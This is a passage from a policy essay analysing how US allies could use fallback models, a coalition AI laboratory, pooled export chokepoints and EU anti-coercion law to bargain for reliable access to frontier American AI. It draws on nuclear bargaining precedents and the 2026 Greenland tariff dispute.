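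*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes a quieter way to use the rivalry between the United States and China. South Korea, Singapore and India are "technological swing states" that delay commitments, work with each power on selected issues and help to write rules that both can accept. Uncertainty about how AI will develop gives them a good excuse to wait. Waiting keeps their options open and may bring better offers from both sides. But a threat to turn to China works only if Washington is fairly sure the country would carry it out. Hedging works by keeping everyone unsure what the country will do, so a government that has hedged for years would find it hard to make such a threat convincing.

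### The risk of depending on Beijing

Europe was moving away from China in 2026. The EU classifies it as a "systemic rival", and French and German leaders want a new power to close entire markets to Chinese goods, according to Reiners. Washington would therefore have trouble believing that these leaders were ready to run their ministries on Chinese cloud services.

China has also shown that it will use an ally's dependence as leverage. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Within days Beijing stopped Nexperia's Chinese factory from exporting the simple chips that carmakers use, and some car factories soon ran short. Beijing exempted chips for civilian use on November 9, according to Caixin Global (2025), and the Dutch suspended their order ten days later. Beijing also suspended its broadest rare-earth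 controls in late 2025 but kept the legal framework in place, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In 2026 China added 14 EU organisations to its export-control list, according to the law firm CMS in *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities*.

The American shutdown in June came with no demand on foreign governments, whereas Beijing used its Nexperia ban to press the Dutch government to reverse a particular decision, and the Dutch backed down. An ally that left American suppliers for Chinese ones because it feared a kill switch could end up depending on a government more willing to use one. Washington has also pressured allies, including Canada under Carney, but most allies would still rather depend on a state that also defends them.

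This objection mostly doesn't apply to downloaded models. Suppose the health ministry, which has a 10% risk of losing 40 in an interruption, keeps a tested Chinese model on its own servers. It might then lose only 10 in an interruption, which would cut its expected loss from 4 to 1 and raise the American model's value to it from 56 to 59 a year. The backup would make the ministry less afraid of a cut-off, but also more willing to keep buying the American model.

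## Building frontier models at home

A downloaded backup model protects an ally only as long as somebody keeps releasing good ones. An ally could instead train its own models and try to match the American ones. No ally is close to matching them, but one might gain bargaining power without finishing the attempt, or even starting it. Governments have won concessions by agreeing not to build nuclear weapons, and research on those deals helps explain when a threat to build is effective.

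### Being paid not to build

Suppose an ally gets 15 a year from its dealings with a leader, and could insist on 24 a year if it had a certain weapon. Building the weapon costs 100 once. The ally could otherwise earn 5% a year on that money, so building would leave it with 24 − 5 = 19 a year. The leader can offer the ally 19 a year not to build. The ally does as well as if it had built, and the leader gives up 19 instead of 24. The smallest offer that works is

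(yearly share after building) − (interest rate × cost of building).

Spaniel's *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why states can agree on such deals. The ally keeps its promise because it would gain nothing by building, and the leader keeps making concessions because the ally would otherwise build. Spaniel calls the possible builder the "rising" state and the state making concessions the "declining" state. With AI the labels are reversed, since the possible builder is the declining ally.

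Spaniel (2019) explains in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* that a potential builder gets nothing in two situations. The first is when building costs too much. If the weapon cost 200, interest at 5% would be 10 a year and the ally would gain only 9, so the leader could ignore the threat. The second is when the leader would use force to stop the project. In the example, a finished weapon would cost the leader 9 a year, which is worth 180 today at the same interest rate. If the leader could stop the project for 100, it would do so, and an ally that expected this would never start.

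An ally can also weaken its bargaining position if its project costs too little. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) concludes that the cost has to be bearable but unattractive. Suppose the leader can stop the project only before it begins, at a cost of 100. If building costs the ally 100, buying the ally off takes an extra 4 a year, worth 80 today, so the leader buys it off. If building costs only 20, buying the ally off takes an extra 8 a year, worth 160 today, so the leader stops the project instead.

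Spaniel gives two main reasons why some states build anyway. The leader may not know how capable the other state is and so offer too little. Or the other state may expect to lose its ability to build, and know that the leader will then stop making concessions, which gives it a reason to build while it can.

### How much progress gives the most leverage

*Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe, 2015) studies governments that used nuclear programmes to bargain with the United States. The hardest step towards a bomb is making the material for it, by enriching uranium or separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. A state that can't yet do either can make only a weak threat, because others can still cut off its supplies or bomb its facilities.

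A state far beyond learning to make bomb material can threaten to build a bomb within weeks, but few will believe its promise not to, so a deal requires more inspections and more dismantling. Its officials and scientists have also become attached to the programme and will resist giving it up. Volpe therefore finds that states have the most leverage when they have just learned to make the material.

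Japan was around that point in the 1960s, when it was negotiating the return of Okinawa, which the United States had governed since the Second World War. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato's government quietly linked the island's return to Japan's decision on nuclear weapons, and Volpe counts the case as a success. The United States returned Okinawa in 1972, but it also had other reasons to do so, such as protests on the island, so it is hard to say how much the nuclear issue contributed.

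Volpe's evidence comes from only seven countries, all of which had the technology and a clear demand. The claim that an earlier threat fails therefore rests on other cases, and South Korea is the main example among allies.

### South Korea's reprocessing plant

President Park Chung-hee had reason to doubt American protection. The United States had withdrawn a division from South Korea in 1971, and President Nixon had approached China without consulting Seoul, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. Park reportedly told scientists to build nuclear bombs by 1977, according to a formerly secret report published by the National Security Archive (2017). South Korea also agreed to buy a small plutonium-separation plant from France.

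In July 1975, White House staff proposed a reply warning Seoul that the reprocessing plant could endanger an American loan for its second US-built power reactor, and offering support if it dropped the idea (Lodal and Elliott, *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*). South Korea refused. By November, Habib and Lord were telling Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that the plant could produce enough plutonium for several bombs a year. They asked whether to press harder, propose a delay, or accept the plant and try to limit the risk (*Korean Reprocessing*, 1975).

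The Ford administration pressed harder, putting the whole security relationship in question. The journalist Don Oberdorfer, quoted by Volpe, called this "the heaviest threat ever wielded by the United States against South Korea". Washington also suspended nuclear cooperation and the reactor loan, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Comparing Contexts*. Canada and France helped the United States, as History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* recounts, and in early 1976 South Korea cancelled the plant.

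Duck of Minerva lists South Korea among the successful deals, while Volpe calls it a failed threat, which seems closer to the truth. South Korea kept its alliance and could go on building American reactors, but it had both before it ordered the plant. It didn't get a lasting promise that American troops would stay. In 1977 President Carter announced a plan to withdraw the ground forces, though he later abandoned most of it.

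South Korea depended on the United States for protection and on French companies for the plant. An ally that wanted to build frontier AI would be in much the same position, except that its essential equipment would come from American companies.

### What a coalition laboratory would cost

In June 2026, days after the American order against Anthropic's models, Leicht's *The Moonshot* estimated that middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier laboratory. Leicht, who had argued with Ball that middle powers should focus on using American AI well, still preferred access deals but thought the debate about AI sovereignty lacked an honest estimate of the cost.

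| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Keeping voters on side, for example with cheaper electricity and payments to host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying the useful parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
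| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American AI agents to write code during the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The chips would need five to six gigawatts of power. Leicht assumes the project needs about as much compute as one major American developer has already scheduled. The project would serve fewer customers than that developer but might do more research, and Leicht expects the American companies to add more capacity. Leicht, who is not a chip specialist, warns that the numbers could be off by a lot but is fairly confident of the order of magnitude.

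The staff budget covers about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other technical staff. They would cost more than at an American company because the project couldn't offer shares that might soon be very valuable. It would also have to compensate people for the shares they gave up by leaving their employers.

Leicht thinks the likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia, with Britain, Japan and South Korea free to join later. Governments would pay most of the initial cost and own the laboratory. If all went well, it might release a frontier model within about two years.

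The project would cost $125 billion a year, roughly half a percent of the three founding members' combined economic output. They could afford that, but it is less clear whether they would rather pay it than accept a refusal from Washington.

A frontier laboratory has to keep spending to stay at the frontier, whereas a nuclear programme has a large initial cost but produces weapons that remain useful for decades. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year and the compute used grows fivefold. The coalition would therefore have to value its own frontier model at roughly $125 billion a year more than its best alternative, minus whatever it could earn from customers. A permanent loss of all American models might justify that expense, but a delay of a few months in getting each new model would not.

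Leicht's compute budget may already be too small. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure from July to September 2026, and this spending was growing fourfold a year. At that pace, it would reach about $160 billion a year by late 2027, and two years at that level would exceed Leicht's whole compute budget. Much of that money pays for serving customers, which the new laboratory would do less of at first, but the comparison shows how quickly an estimate made in June can become outdated.

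Leicht offers the essay both as a plan and as a demonstration that the plan is unrealistic, and ends by predicting, "In the real world, none of this will happen." If the person who has worked out the cost in most detail doubts that governments would pay it, American officials have little reason to make concessions to stop them from building their own models.

### What the national programmes have achieved

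Existing programmes are a better guide to what allies are willing to spend. The French developer Mistral raised about $2 billion in September 2025 at a $14 billion valuation, in a round led by ASML, according to Fortune (2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $2 billion on compute in about 18 days. In return, Europe has a developer whose models companies can use under European law and run on their own machines. ASML uses the models in its products and research.

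Cohere, Canada's leading AI developer, also sells to businesses and governments. It had raised about $1.6 billion by late 2025, and in April 2026 it made a deal with Germany's Aleph Alpha. Leicht wants the coalition laboratory to absorb such companies but not to be built around them, because none has come near the frontier and top researchers would see a laboratory built around them as a continuation of past failures.

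In 2025 South Korea announced about 530 billion won (some $390 million) for a competition between five domestic teams. The country produced eight notable models that year, a good result for modest spending. Japan's Noetra, which is working towards a model for robots, plans to use less than 1% as many chips as Leicht's laboratory would.

National AI programmes may well be worth the money, because they train engineers, produce models that handle local languages better and give governments a domestic supplier. But Brookings doubts that scattered national projects costing a few billion dollars each can change the strategic balance. They do not yet give any ally the capability it would need to make a credible threat to build frontier models without the leader.

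For AI, the equivalent would probably be a very large stock of chips that the ally already owns and a team that has run large training projects. Washington can refuse to license the next shipment, but it can't easily take back chips in an allied government's data centre. An ally that bought the chips for ordinary purposes before announcing any plan to compete would have a much more credible threat than one that announced the plan first. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), an earlier proposal for a joint laboratory, likewise urges countries to act before their dependence deepens, and cites Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents.

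### How Washington could stop the project

The United States could obstruct a coalition laboratory in several ways, most simply by restricting its supply of chips. Nvidia is an American company, and Washington already has the legal power to restrict the company's exports. Leicht thinks Washington might even refuse chips to allies while selling them to China. Refusing chips to China encourages it to develop its own, whereas allies have no comparable industry that would benefit from a refusal.

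Leicht proposes that coalition members threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, materials and perhaps memory if Washington blocks the sale of chips to them. Nvidia needs those supplies and would like another large customer, so it might lobby the government on the coalition's behalf. The demand would also be modest, since Washington would only have to let an American company make a sale. But the coalition's threat to build its own models would then depend on its threat to withhold inputs, a threat the Dutch have so far been unwilling to use.

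Delay could be almost as effective as refusal. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. At that rate, the same delay would cost five gigawatts of data centres at least $25 billion. For a frontier project, the lost time would matter more than the money. If the compute used to train frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, then by the time a laboratory has spent two years matching today's models, the newest ones will be trained with 25 times as much.

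The project would also need people and software from its competitors. Leicht calls hiring researchers from American laboratories a partly legal form of industrial espionage, because the researchers bring methods with them. New hires can bring less as the companies tell fewer of their staff about each advance. The companies could also raise pay to keep people or hire away the coalition's best researchers. The project would need its competitors' software because AI agents now do much of a laboratory's coding, but Leicht notes that Anthropic has already limited the use of its most advanced models for developing competing ones.

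Governments could also leave. The United States might offer Britain large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls if it stayed out. Leicht proposes that members commit money and facilities they couldn't take back. This would make leaving expensive but might also make joining less attractive.

The plan is also difficult to use as a bargaining tool. Leicht expects the United States to keep selling chips partly because many Americans would not think the project could succeed, but the United States will make concessions to prevent the project only if it thinks the project could succeed. An ally that makes its threat convincing enough to earn a concession therefore also gives the United States a reason to cut off the chips. In Spaniel's terms, the United States would then stop the project instead of making concessions, as it did with South Korea.

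The ally's best chance is therefore a project that Washington takes seriously but could stop only by damaging its own interests. Stopping it would hurt Nvidia and risk a quarrel with several allies at once. If that would harm the United States more than guaranteeing the ally access to American models, Washington might prefer to offer the guarantee.

### Why a trailing model is not like a small arsenal

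A few crude nuclear weapons can deter a country with thousands of better ones, because even one explosion would be a catastrophe, but a crude AI model doesn't have this effect. In cyber defence, for example, last year's model may miss weaknesses that an attacker's newer model finds. An ally that spends years reaching today's frontier could therefore end up with a model much less useful than it expected.

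This also affects what the ally can offer in return for a concession. A government that suspends a nuclear programme keeps its knowledge and can often resume later, whereas much of an AI laboratory's work becomes outdated if it stops training for a year. The ally's promise not to compete is therefore easier to believe than a nuclear state's, but Washington can also withdraw its concession sooner. Spaniel describes this problem for a state that is about to lose the ability to build.

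Leicht applies similar reasoning to "fast followers", developers that aim to stay a few months behind the frontier. If the United States withholds its best models and those models determine economic and military power, being second doesn't help an ally. If the United States keeps selling them, an ally is better off buying. Either way, Leicht sees no strong strategic case for a large public project to build a follower, although private ones could be useful.

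But access can also be lost temporarily, as it was for 18 days in June. A follower is useful insurance against such interruptions, even if it would be a poor substitute over ten years. Leicht's argument also gives less weight to work for which last year's model is good enough, such as summarising a hospital's patient records, which doesn't require outwitting a rival with a better model.

### Good enough keeps getting cheaper

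For work of that kind, the ally's position improves over time because costs are falling. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of graduate-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

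The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold. An ally that waits a year or two therefore avoids most of the extra cost of being early.

These figures cover the cost of running a model but not of training it. An ally can avoid most of the training cost by starting from an open-weight model, Chinese or otherwise. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. A government with a modest data centre could shorten that lag.

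Staying at the frontier has become more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the newest models rises three- to 18-fold. The cost gap between a good-enough fallback and a frontier laboratory is therefore widening. A middle power can afford the fallback on its own but would struggle to pay for a frontier laboratory even with partners.

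Falling costs also benefit American developers. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that open models are a smaller threat than they appear, because the frontier companies also keep reducing the price of any given level of performance. An ally's fallback gets better and cheaper every year, but the American product it would replace does too.

Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes that middle powers keep the market competitive by pooling money and talent to build a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier. The model would cost far less than Leicht's laboratory, and neither Washington nor Beijing could withdraw it.

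In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht gave two reasons why the United States would dislike a follower that stayed four months behind. American agencies would have only four months to prepare defences before everyone, including terrorists, had the same abilities. American companies would have only four months to sell each model before a free one undercut it.

An ally would gain little bargaining power by threatening to release an open-weight model, because a leader makes concessions only to prevent something that would hurt it. The best open-weight models were already only about four months behind the frontier in early 2026, and many of them were Chinese. An allied model equally far behind would add little to the harm, so Washington would have little reason to make concessions to prevent its release. That could change if China stopped releasing its best models and the allied one became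 the strongest that anybody could download.

guywj's *The Future’s Not Set* (2026), a reply to Leicht, worries that the $500 billion figure could become a reason to do nothing, and would have allies pool their chokepoints first.

### What a fallback is worth in a negotiation

A fallback limits what an American developer can charge. Suppose the developer's model is worth 60 a year to a health ministry, while a fallback is worth 50 and costs 5 to run. The ministry would switch if the American model cost more than 15. Without an alternative, it might pay up to 60. But competition between American developers may already keep the price below 15, in which case the fallback would not lower it.

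A domestic backup is less helpful in winning a guarantee of access. For the ministry that faces a 10% risk of an interruption each year, a perfect guarantee is worth 4 a year without a backup but only 1 with one. An ally that would have accepted losing 3 a year in a dispute to win the guarantee no longer has a reason to, so its threat to start one may no longer be credible.

The effect is different when the dispute is about something other than access to AI. Suppose an ally would gain 5 a year by successfully resisting an American tariff, but the dispute would cost it 6, including 4 from losing American AI models in retaliation. The ally gives in. If a fallback reduces the loss from retaliation from 4 to 1, the whole dispute costs 3, and resisting becomes worthwhile. A national model could therefore make it harder for Washington to use its best systems as leverage over trade, even if having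 one would never persuade Washington to share them.

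## Pooling threats across several allies

Even the allies with the strongest positions have had to bargain with the United States on their own. The Dutch could delay chip factories but couldn't match American retaliation, and South Korea gave up its reprocessing plant once Washington called the whole alliance into question. After the June 2026 cut-off, two writers proposed that allies combine their threats and bargain as a group.

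Judith Dada proposed in *The Economist* that several allies bargain as a group. She also co-wrote *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues), a scenario about how mistakes over AI could harm Europe. As guywj summarises the proposal, the group would combine ASML's machines from the Netherlands, high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, chipmaking equipment from Japan, energy from Canada and Norway, industrial data from Germany, and talent and security expertise from Britain. In return, it would ask for access to frontier American models.

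guywj accepts that ASML alone has won the Dutch almost nothing, but thinks several countries could withstand American retaliation better than one. The proposal is also cheap. The chokepoints already exist, whereas Leicht's $500 billion laboratory might still fail. If the group won access, its members would save that money. If it fell apart, guywj argues, they would at least have had an inexpensive trial run for the laboratory.

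A failed attempt could do more harm than guywj acknowledges, unless the group falls apart before it has threatened anything. Washington would learn which members give way first, and American companies would start looking for other suppliers. Any retaliation would do damage whether or not the group survived.

### What a group adds

Allies acting together can leave the leader with fewer substitutes than one ally acting alone. If the Dutch stopped selling immersion DUV machines, chipmakers could turn to Japan's Nikon. If Japan stopped as well, they would have no other supplier.

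However, most of the inputs on Dada's list can't replace one another. An AI chip needs lithography, memory and chemicals, so completely cutting off any one of them would eventually halt production. Cutting off all three would mainly help the group with timing, because a memory shortage would hurt soonest and a lithography shortage would last longest.

Countries that sell the same thing gain the most by acting together, but a single defector can undo their work by supplying everyone. If each country sells something different and essential, a defector can restore the supply of only its own product, but acting together also adds less, because the others could do nearly as much harm without that country.

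Allies can offer energy, data and expertise more easily than they can withhold them. American developers can build data centres in the Gulf instead of Norway, German companies own most of Germany's industrial data, and British experts can take jobs in San Francisco. Canada already sells electricity to the United States, but when Ontario put a 25% surcharge on its exports in March 2025, it suspended the surcharge a day later, after President Trump threatened to double tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium.

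A group can also share the losses from retaliation. If American retaliation against the Netherlands did damage worth 14, seven countries could bear 2 each. Retaliating against all seven would also hurt Americans more, because importers avoiding a tariff on Dutch goods could no longer switch to German or Japanese ones. But Washington can extend the Foreign Direct Product Rule to several countries almost as easily as to one. Allies also can't share some losses. Canada, for example, could not replace the American troops in South Korea.

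### How the leader could buy off one member

Suppose that three invented countries, X, Y and Z, threaten to stop exports unless the AI leader guarantees them access to its models. Each guarantee is worth 10 to the country that receives it and leaves the leader 3 worse off. If all three stopped exporting, each would lose 6 and the leader would lose 24, after which the leader would give in. If only X and Y stopped, the leader would lose just 2, because Z's factories would make up most of the shortage. The leader would refuse their demand, since two guarantees would leave it 6 worse off.

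The joint stop leaves all three better off, because each loses 6 and gains 10. But the leader can offer Z a private deal with the guarantee and a tariff cut that is worth 2 to Z and costs the leader 2.

| What happens | X and Y each get | Z gets | The leader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader gives in at once | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| All three stop, then the leader gives in | 4 | 4 | 33 |
| Z takes the private deal, and X and Y give up | 0 | 12 | 5 |
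| Z takes the private deal, and X and Y stop anyway | −6 | 12 | 7 |

Z is better off taking the deal, whatever the leader would otherwise have done. The leader gives up 5, compared with 24 for the stop alone or 9 for satisfying everyone.

Distrust makes Z even easier to win over. Suppose Z thinks there is a 50% chance that Y will make its own deal first, which would leave Z with nothing. Staying loyal is then worth at most 5 on average, so Z would accept a weaker guarantee worth 6.

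A penalty for leaving could hold the group together. The leader will never spend more than 9 on Z, because it could satisfy all three countries for 9. The guarantee uses 3 of that, leaving 6 for tariff cuts and other favours, so the best offer Z could receive is worth 16. If Z expects the leader to give in at once, staying is worth 10, and any penalty above 6 is enough. If Z expects to go through the stop first, staying is worth only 4, and the penalty must be above 12.

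Each country could pay a deposit of that size into a common fund and forfeit it if it left. If the remaining members divided the forfeited deposit, they would have a reason to enforce the rule. But to cover the harder case, each government would have to deposit more than 12 for a guarantee worth 10, which few parliaments would welcome.

Shared compensation solves a different problem, which is that some members would suffer more than others. Suppose the stop costs Z 12 and X and Y only 3 each. Z would lose 2 by joining, while X and Y would gain 7 each. If X and Y each pay Z 3, all three gain 4. Among the real candidates, South Korea would probably need such payments the most, because its economy depends heavily on memory chips.

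But compensation can't protect the group from the leader's best offer. To resist an offer worth 16, each of the three allies would need at least 16 from staying, or 48 in total. Even an immediate victory brings them only 30 together. If X and Y pay Z enough to keep it loyal, they have less left, and the leader can win them over more easily. A group therefore needs a penalty for leaving even if it shares its losses fairly.

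Brookings, which opposes using inputs as pressure, suggests a rule for joint AI projects that would have a similar effect. Countries would get subsidised computing power, shared models and access to each other's public contracts only while they kept contributing. The other members would lose little by refusing these benefits to a defector, so the penalty would be credible. Major spending decisions would need a supermajority instead of unanimity, so no single member could hold out for special treatment.

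Countries will fear losing such benefits only if the benefits are valuable. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had its own balance sheet and binding orders from its first customers, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had little capital and no product that a single party was responsible for. A country could abandon a project like Gaia-X and lose almost nothing.

### Which members would give way

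The leader would approach the ally with the most to lose. Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* warns that eastern EU members need American troops to deter Russia and might yield to pressure in a stand-off over access to AI models. Including these countries in the decision could therefore reduce Europe's leverage, and the gain from acting through the whole EU may not outweigh the added difficulty of coordination.

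A smaller group would avoid some of these problems. A country that supplies nothing the leader needs would not make a joint halt in supplies more harmful to the leader, but it could still vote against one. Leaving out eastern Europe would not remove the security problem, because Japan and South Korea supply two of the most important inputs and also depend on American forces. The two would also have to trust each other, even though Japan restricted exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea in 2019.

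France, by contrast, was in a strong position when it held up the EU's entry into Pax Silica, because Washington needed every member's consent. A group making a threat is in a weak position, because the threat fails if even one country leaves.

### What EU law allows

Only two of the seven countries on Dada's list, Germany and the Netherlands, belong to the EU. The others would use their own export laws. EU members share a common list of sensitive goods, but Casteels notes that export control remains a national power. The European Commission therefore can't order the Dutch to withhold a machine under these rules.

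EU law lets a member state add goods to its own export controls for reasons of public security or human rights. A government that stopped exports to get better access to AI would have to show that its security was at stake, and an exporter might challenge it in court. Losing access to all frontier models might persuade a judge, but a dispute over prices probably would not.

The EU's main tool for joint retaliation is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a particular policy. ORF America's *Trump's Greenland Reversal* lists limits on public contracts, financial services, intellectual property and foreign investment as possible responses. American Action Forum's *The Shipment* also lists export controls. A majority of member states could therefore,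 in principle, restrict exports of Dutch machines even if the Dutch government objected, although Dutch officials would have to enforce the decision.

| | National export controls | Anti-Coercion Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The exporting country's government | The Commission investigates, and the member states vote |
| What it can restrict | Exports of sensitive goods and technology | Trade in goods and services, public contracts, investment and intellectual property |
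| When a government can use it | When it sees a security risk | After a foreign government has used or threatened economic coercion |
| How fast it works | Days or weeks if the goods already need a licence | Up to about a year |

The Commission has four months to investigate, and governments then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether coercion has taken place. If talks fail, the Commission can take up to six months to prepare a response. These are upper limits, and frightened governments could move faster.

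The vote requires at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. ORF America thinks this gives France and Germany an effective veto. They would formally need at least two other countries to block a decision, but it is hard to imagine the EU starting a trade war that both opposed.

An ally could not use the instrument just because it wanted access to a model. The June cut-off would probably not have qualified, because Washington made no demand of European governments. The MATCH Act looks more like coercion, since it is meant to change Dutch policy.

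The instrument is therefore more useful for protecting an EU member than for making demands. If Washington threatened tariffs to make the Dutch resume exports, the EU could threaten to retaliate as a bloc. That would partly make up for the Netherlands' inability to match American escalation alone. The instrument would not directly help Japan, South Korea, Canada, Norway or Britain.

### The Greenland dispute

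In January 2026 the EU had a chance to try such a counter-threat. President Trump wanted to acquire Greenland, a self-governing part of NATO member Denmark. Eight European countries responded by announcing they would send troops there, in coordination with Greenland's government. On January 17 Trump threatened all eight with a 10% tariff from February 1, rising to 25% by June 1 if they had not formally supported an American purchase, according to CSIS's *Why Economic Coercion Over Greenland Would Backfire*. The threat conflicted with a trade deal the EU and the United States had made six months earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Greenland Threats Reopen Tariff Wounds in Europe* (2026).

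Six of the eight, including Denmark, France and Germany, were EU members, while Britain and Norway were not. The EU paused ratification of the trade deal, and European leaders began discussing the Anti-Coercion Instrument. They could also retaliate more quickly by letting suspended tariffs take effect. The EU had already approved tariffs on about $110 billion of American exports and then suspended them, according to the Cato Institute. The suspension was due to expire in early February, within a week of the first American tariffs. The retaliation would then begin unless Europeans acted to stop it, which made the threat more believable than one that needed a new vote.

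The allies were not fully united. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, reportedly urged Macron to soften the response because Germany depends more heavily on exports. But no country accepted the American demand.

Trump withdrew the tariff threat on January 21, after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, at Davos. Trump cited a "framework of a future deal" but gave no details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Drops Tariff Threat After ‘Framework’ Greenland Deal* (2026). A defence agreement settled the wider dispute in September.

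Elaine Kamarck of Brookings credits the prospect of European retaliation for Trump's retreat from his Greenland threats. She calls the Anti-Coercion Instrument Europe's most powerful weapon, although the EU had never used it. She also gives investors some of the credit, writing of Trump, "A coordinated opposition, backed by sliding markets, seems to hem him in," as quoted in MEAWW's *Trump likely pulled back Greenland threats over fear of Europe's 'bazooka option'*.

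Markets may have influenced Trump's retreat more than the EU did. His tariff threat had caused a mass sell-off the day before he retreated, according to *Trump finds a ‘solution’ to Greenland crisis* (Roytburg, 2026). In April 2025, he had paused most of his new tariffs after bond prices fell sharply, and no European retaliation was in force at the time. But the two explanations overlap, because investors had more reason to sell if they expected Europe to retaliate.

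The announcement was vague enough to fit two other explanations. Trump may have got something from Rutte that seemed worth the retreat, in which case the Europeans made a concession of their own. Or he may have only ever meant the tariffs as an opening bid, in which case the European threat may have been unnecessary.

European resistance probably helped because it made a costly trade war look likely. That is encouraging for allies facing a new demand. It is much weaker evidence that they could win access to AI, because Trump only had to cancel tariffs that had not begun, whereas a guarantee of access would require the United States to keep providing it for years.

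Washington also made it easy for the Europeans to stay united. It threatened eight countries at once, over territory that no Danish government could give up. In a dispute about AI, it could offer Germany early access to a new model and threaten only the Dutch. Germany would then have much more reason to settle separately than it had in January.

### What Canada and the EU have agreed

Allies have begun to cooperate more closely on technology, but they have not promised to make threats together. Canada and the EU held the first meeting of their Digital Partnership Council in December 2025 (Government of Canada, *Joint Statement of the first meeting*, 2025). In February 2026, Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to expand secure computing capacity and reduce "strategic dependencies" (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign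 Technology Alliance*, 2026). The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* finds that technology agreements between middle powers are increasing rapidly.

The most ambitious of these is the Alliance for the Future, which Canada and the EU launched in Montreal on October 30, 2026. In their *Joint Statement* (2026), they promise to work together on AI infrastructure, including "trusted and sovereign cloud" services, computing power, data and models. They also plan to make Canada the EU's first "associate member", a status that does not yet exist. They intend to define the relationship by their 2027 summit, according to The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG* (2026).

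Only three of the technology measures had gone beyond proposals, according to Scott (2026), in *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray*:

- Canada has joined the EU's supercomputing programme. Its researchers and companies will be able to use JUPITER, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, according to Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026).
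- The two sides have finished negotiating a digital trade agreement, which covers data flows and online transactions but is not yet in force.
- They have also negotiated an agreement between their competition authorities.

Canada and the EU also want to work towards recognising each other's AI safety assessments, which could save a developer from being tested twice. A draft of their joint statement included a goal of letting Canadian companies bid for cloud and AI contracts that usually go to European ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *As Americans play ‘power game,’ draft document shows Canada-EU response* (2026). That would begin to create the shared market that Brookings recommends.

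None of these measures obliges Canada to stop exports if the Netherlands does, or the EU to compensate Canada for American tariffs. Under the partnership, Canada would lose something by deserting Europe, but not much yet. The European supercomputer JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, less than 1% of the number Leicht thinks a frontier laboratory would need, and Canada shares it with most of Europe. Canada's trade in digital services with the EU was almost €20 billion in 2025, but Canada depends far more on the American market. If Washington again threatened a 100% tariff on Canadian goods, access to JUPITER would not keep Canada in a joint halt to exports.

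Patrick Leblond, who studies public and international affairs at the University of Ottawa, expects Washington to try to stop allies from banding together. "Divide and conquer, that's the power approach," he told The Canadian Press. He also thinks it will be a challenge to keep the partnership going beyond the next elections.

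## How long a threat lasts and whether concessions can be kept

If allies stayed united long enough to win access to American AI, the United States would have to keep providing it for years, probably while needing those allies less and less. The one-round model can't show whether it would, because the game ends once the two sides have divided the territory. Powell therefore also studies bargaining over many rounds, in which the balance of power shifts over time.

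### A promise the leader would not keep

In the longer game, the two sides share a fixed benefit each period, say one unit a year from working together on AI. They can agree on how to divide this year's unit, but they can't commit to any later division. Either side can also act, which destroys part of the benefits but secures that side an expected share of what is left. A side's lock-in value is the total it can secure by acting now instead of continuing to bargain.

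Suppose next year's benefits count for 90% as much as this year's (a discount factor, δ, of 0.9). The whole stream is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 today. A conflict again destroys a fifth of the value, so d = 0.20. If the ally's p is 0.30, its lock-in value is 0.30 × 0.80 × 10 = 2.4, and the leader's is 0.70 × 0.80 × 10 = 5.6. Next year, p falls to 0.10 and stays there, so the ally's lock-in value drops to 0.8 and the leader's rises to 7.2.

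To stop the ally from acting this year, the leader has to offer it at least 2.4 in total. The leader can hand over the whole of this year's unit and promise a share of what comes later. But nobody would believe a promise that left the leader with less than 7.2 next year, because the leader could then get 7.2 by acting. That leaves at most 2.8 for the ally, worth 2.52 today. The leader can therefore credibly offer up to 3.52 in total, which is more than the 2.4 required.

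Powell's inefficiency condition states the general rule. Bargaining fails when power shifts by more, in one period, than the surplus from agreement. If B is the value of the whole stream and M is a side's lock-in value, it fails when

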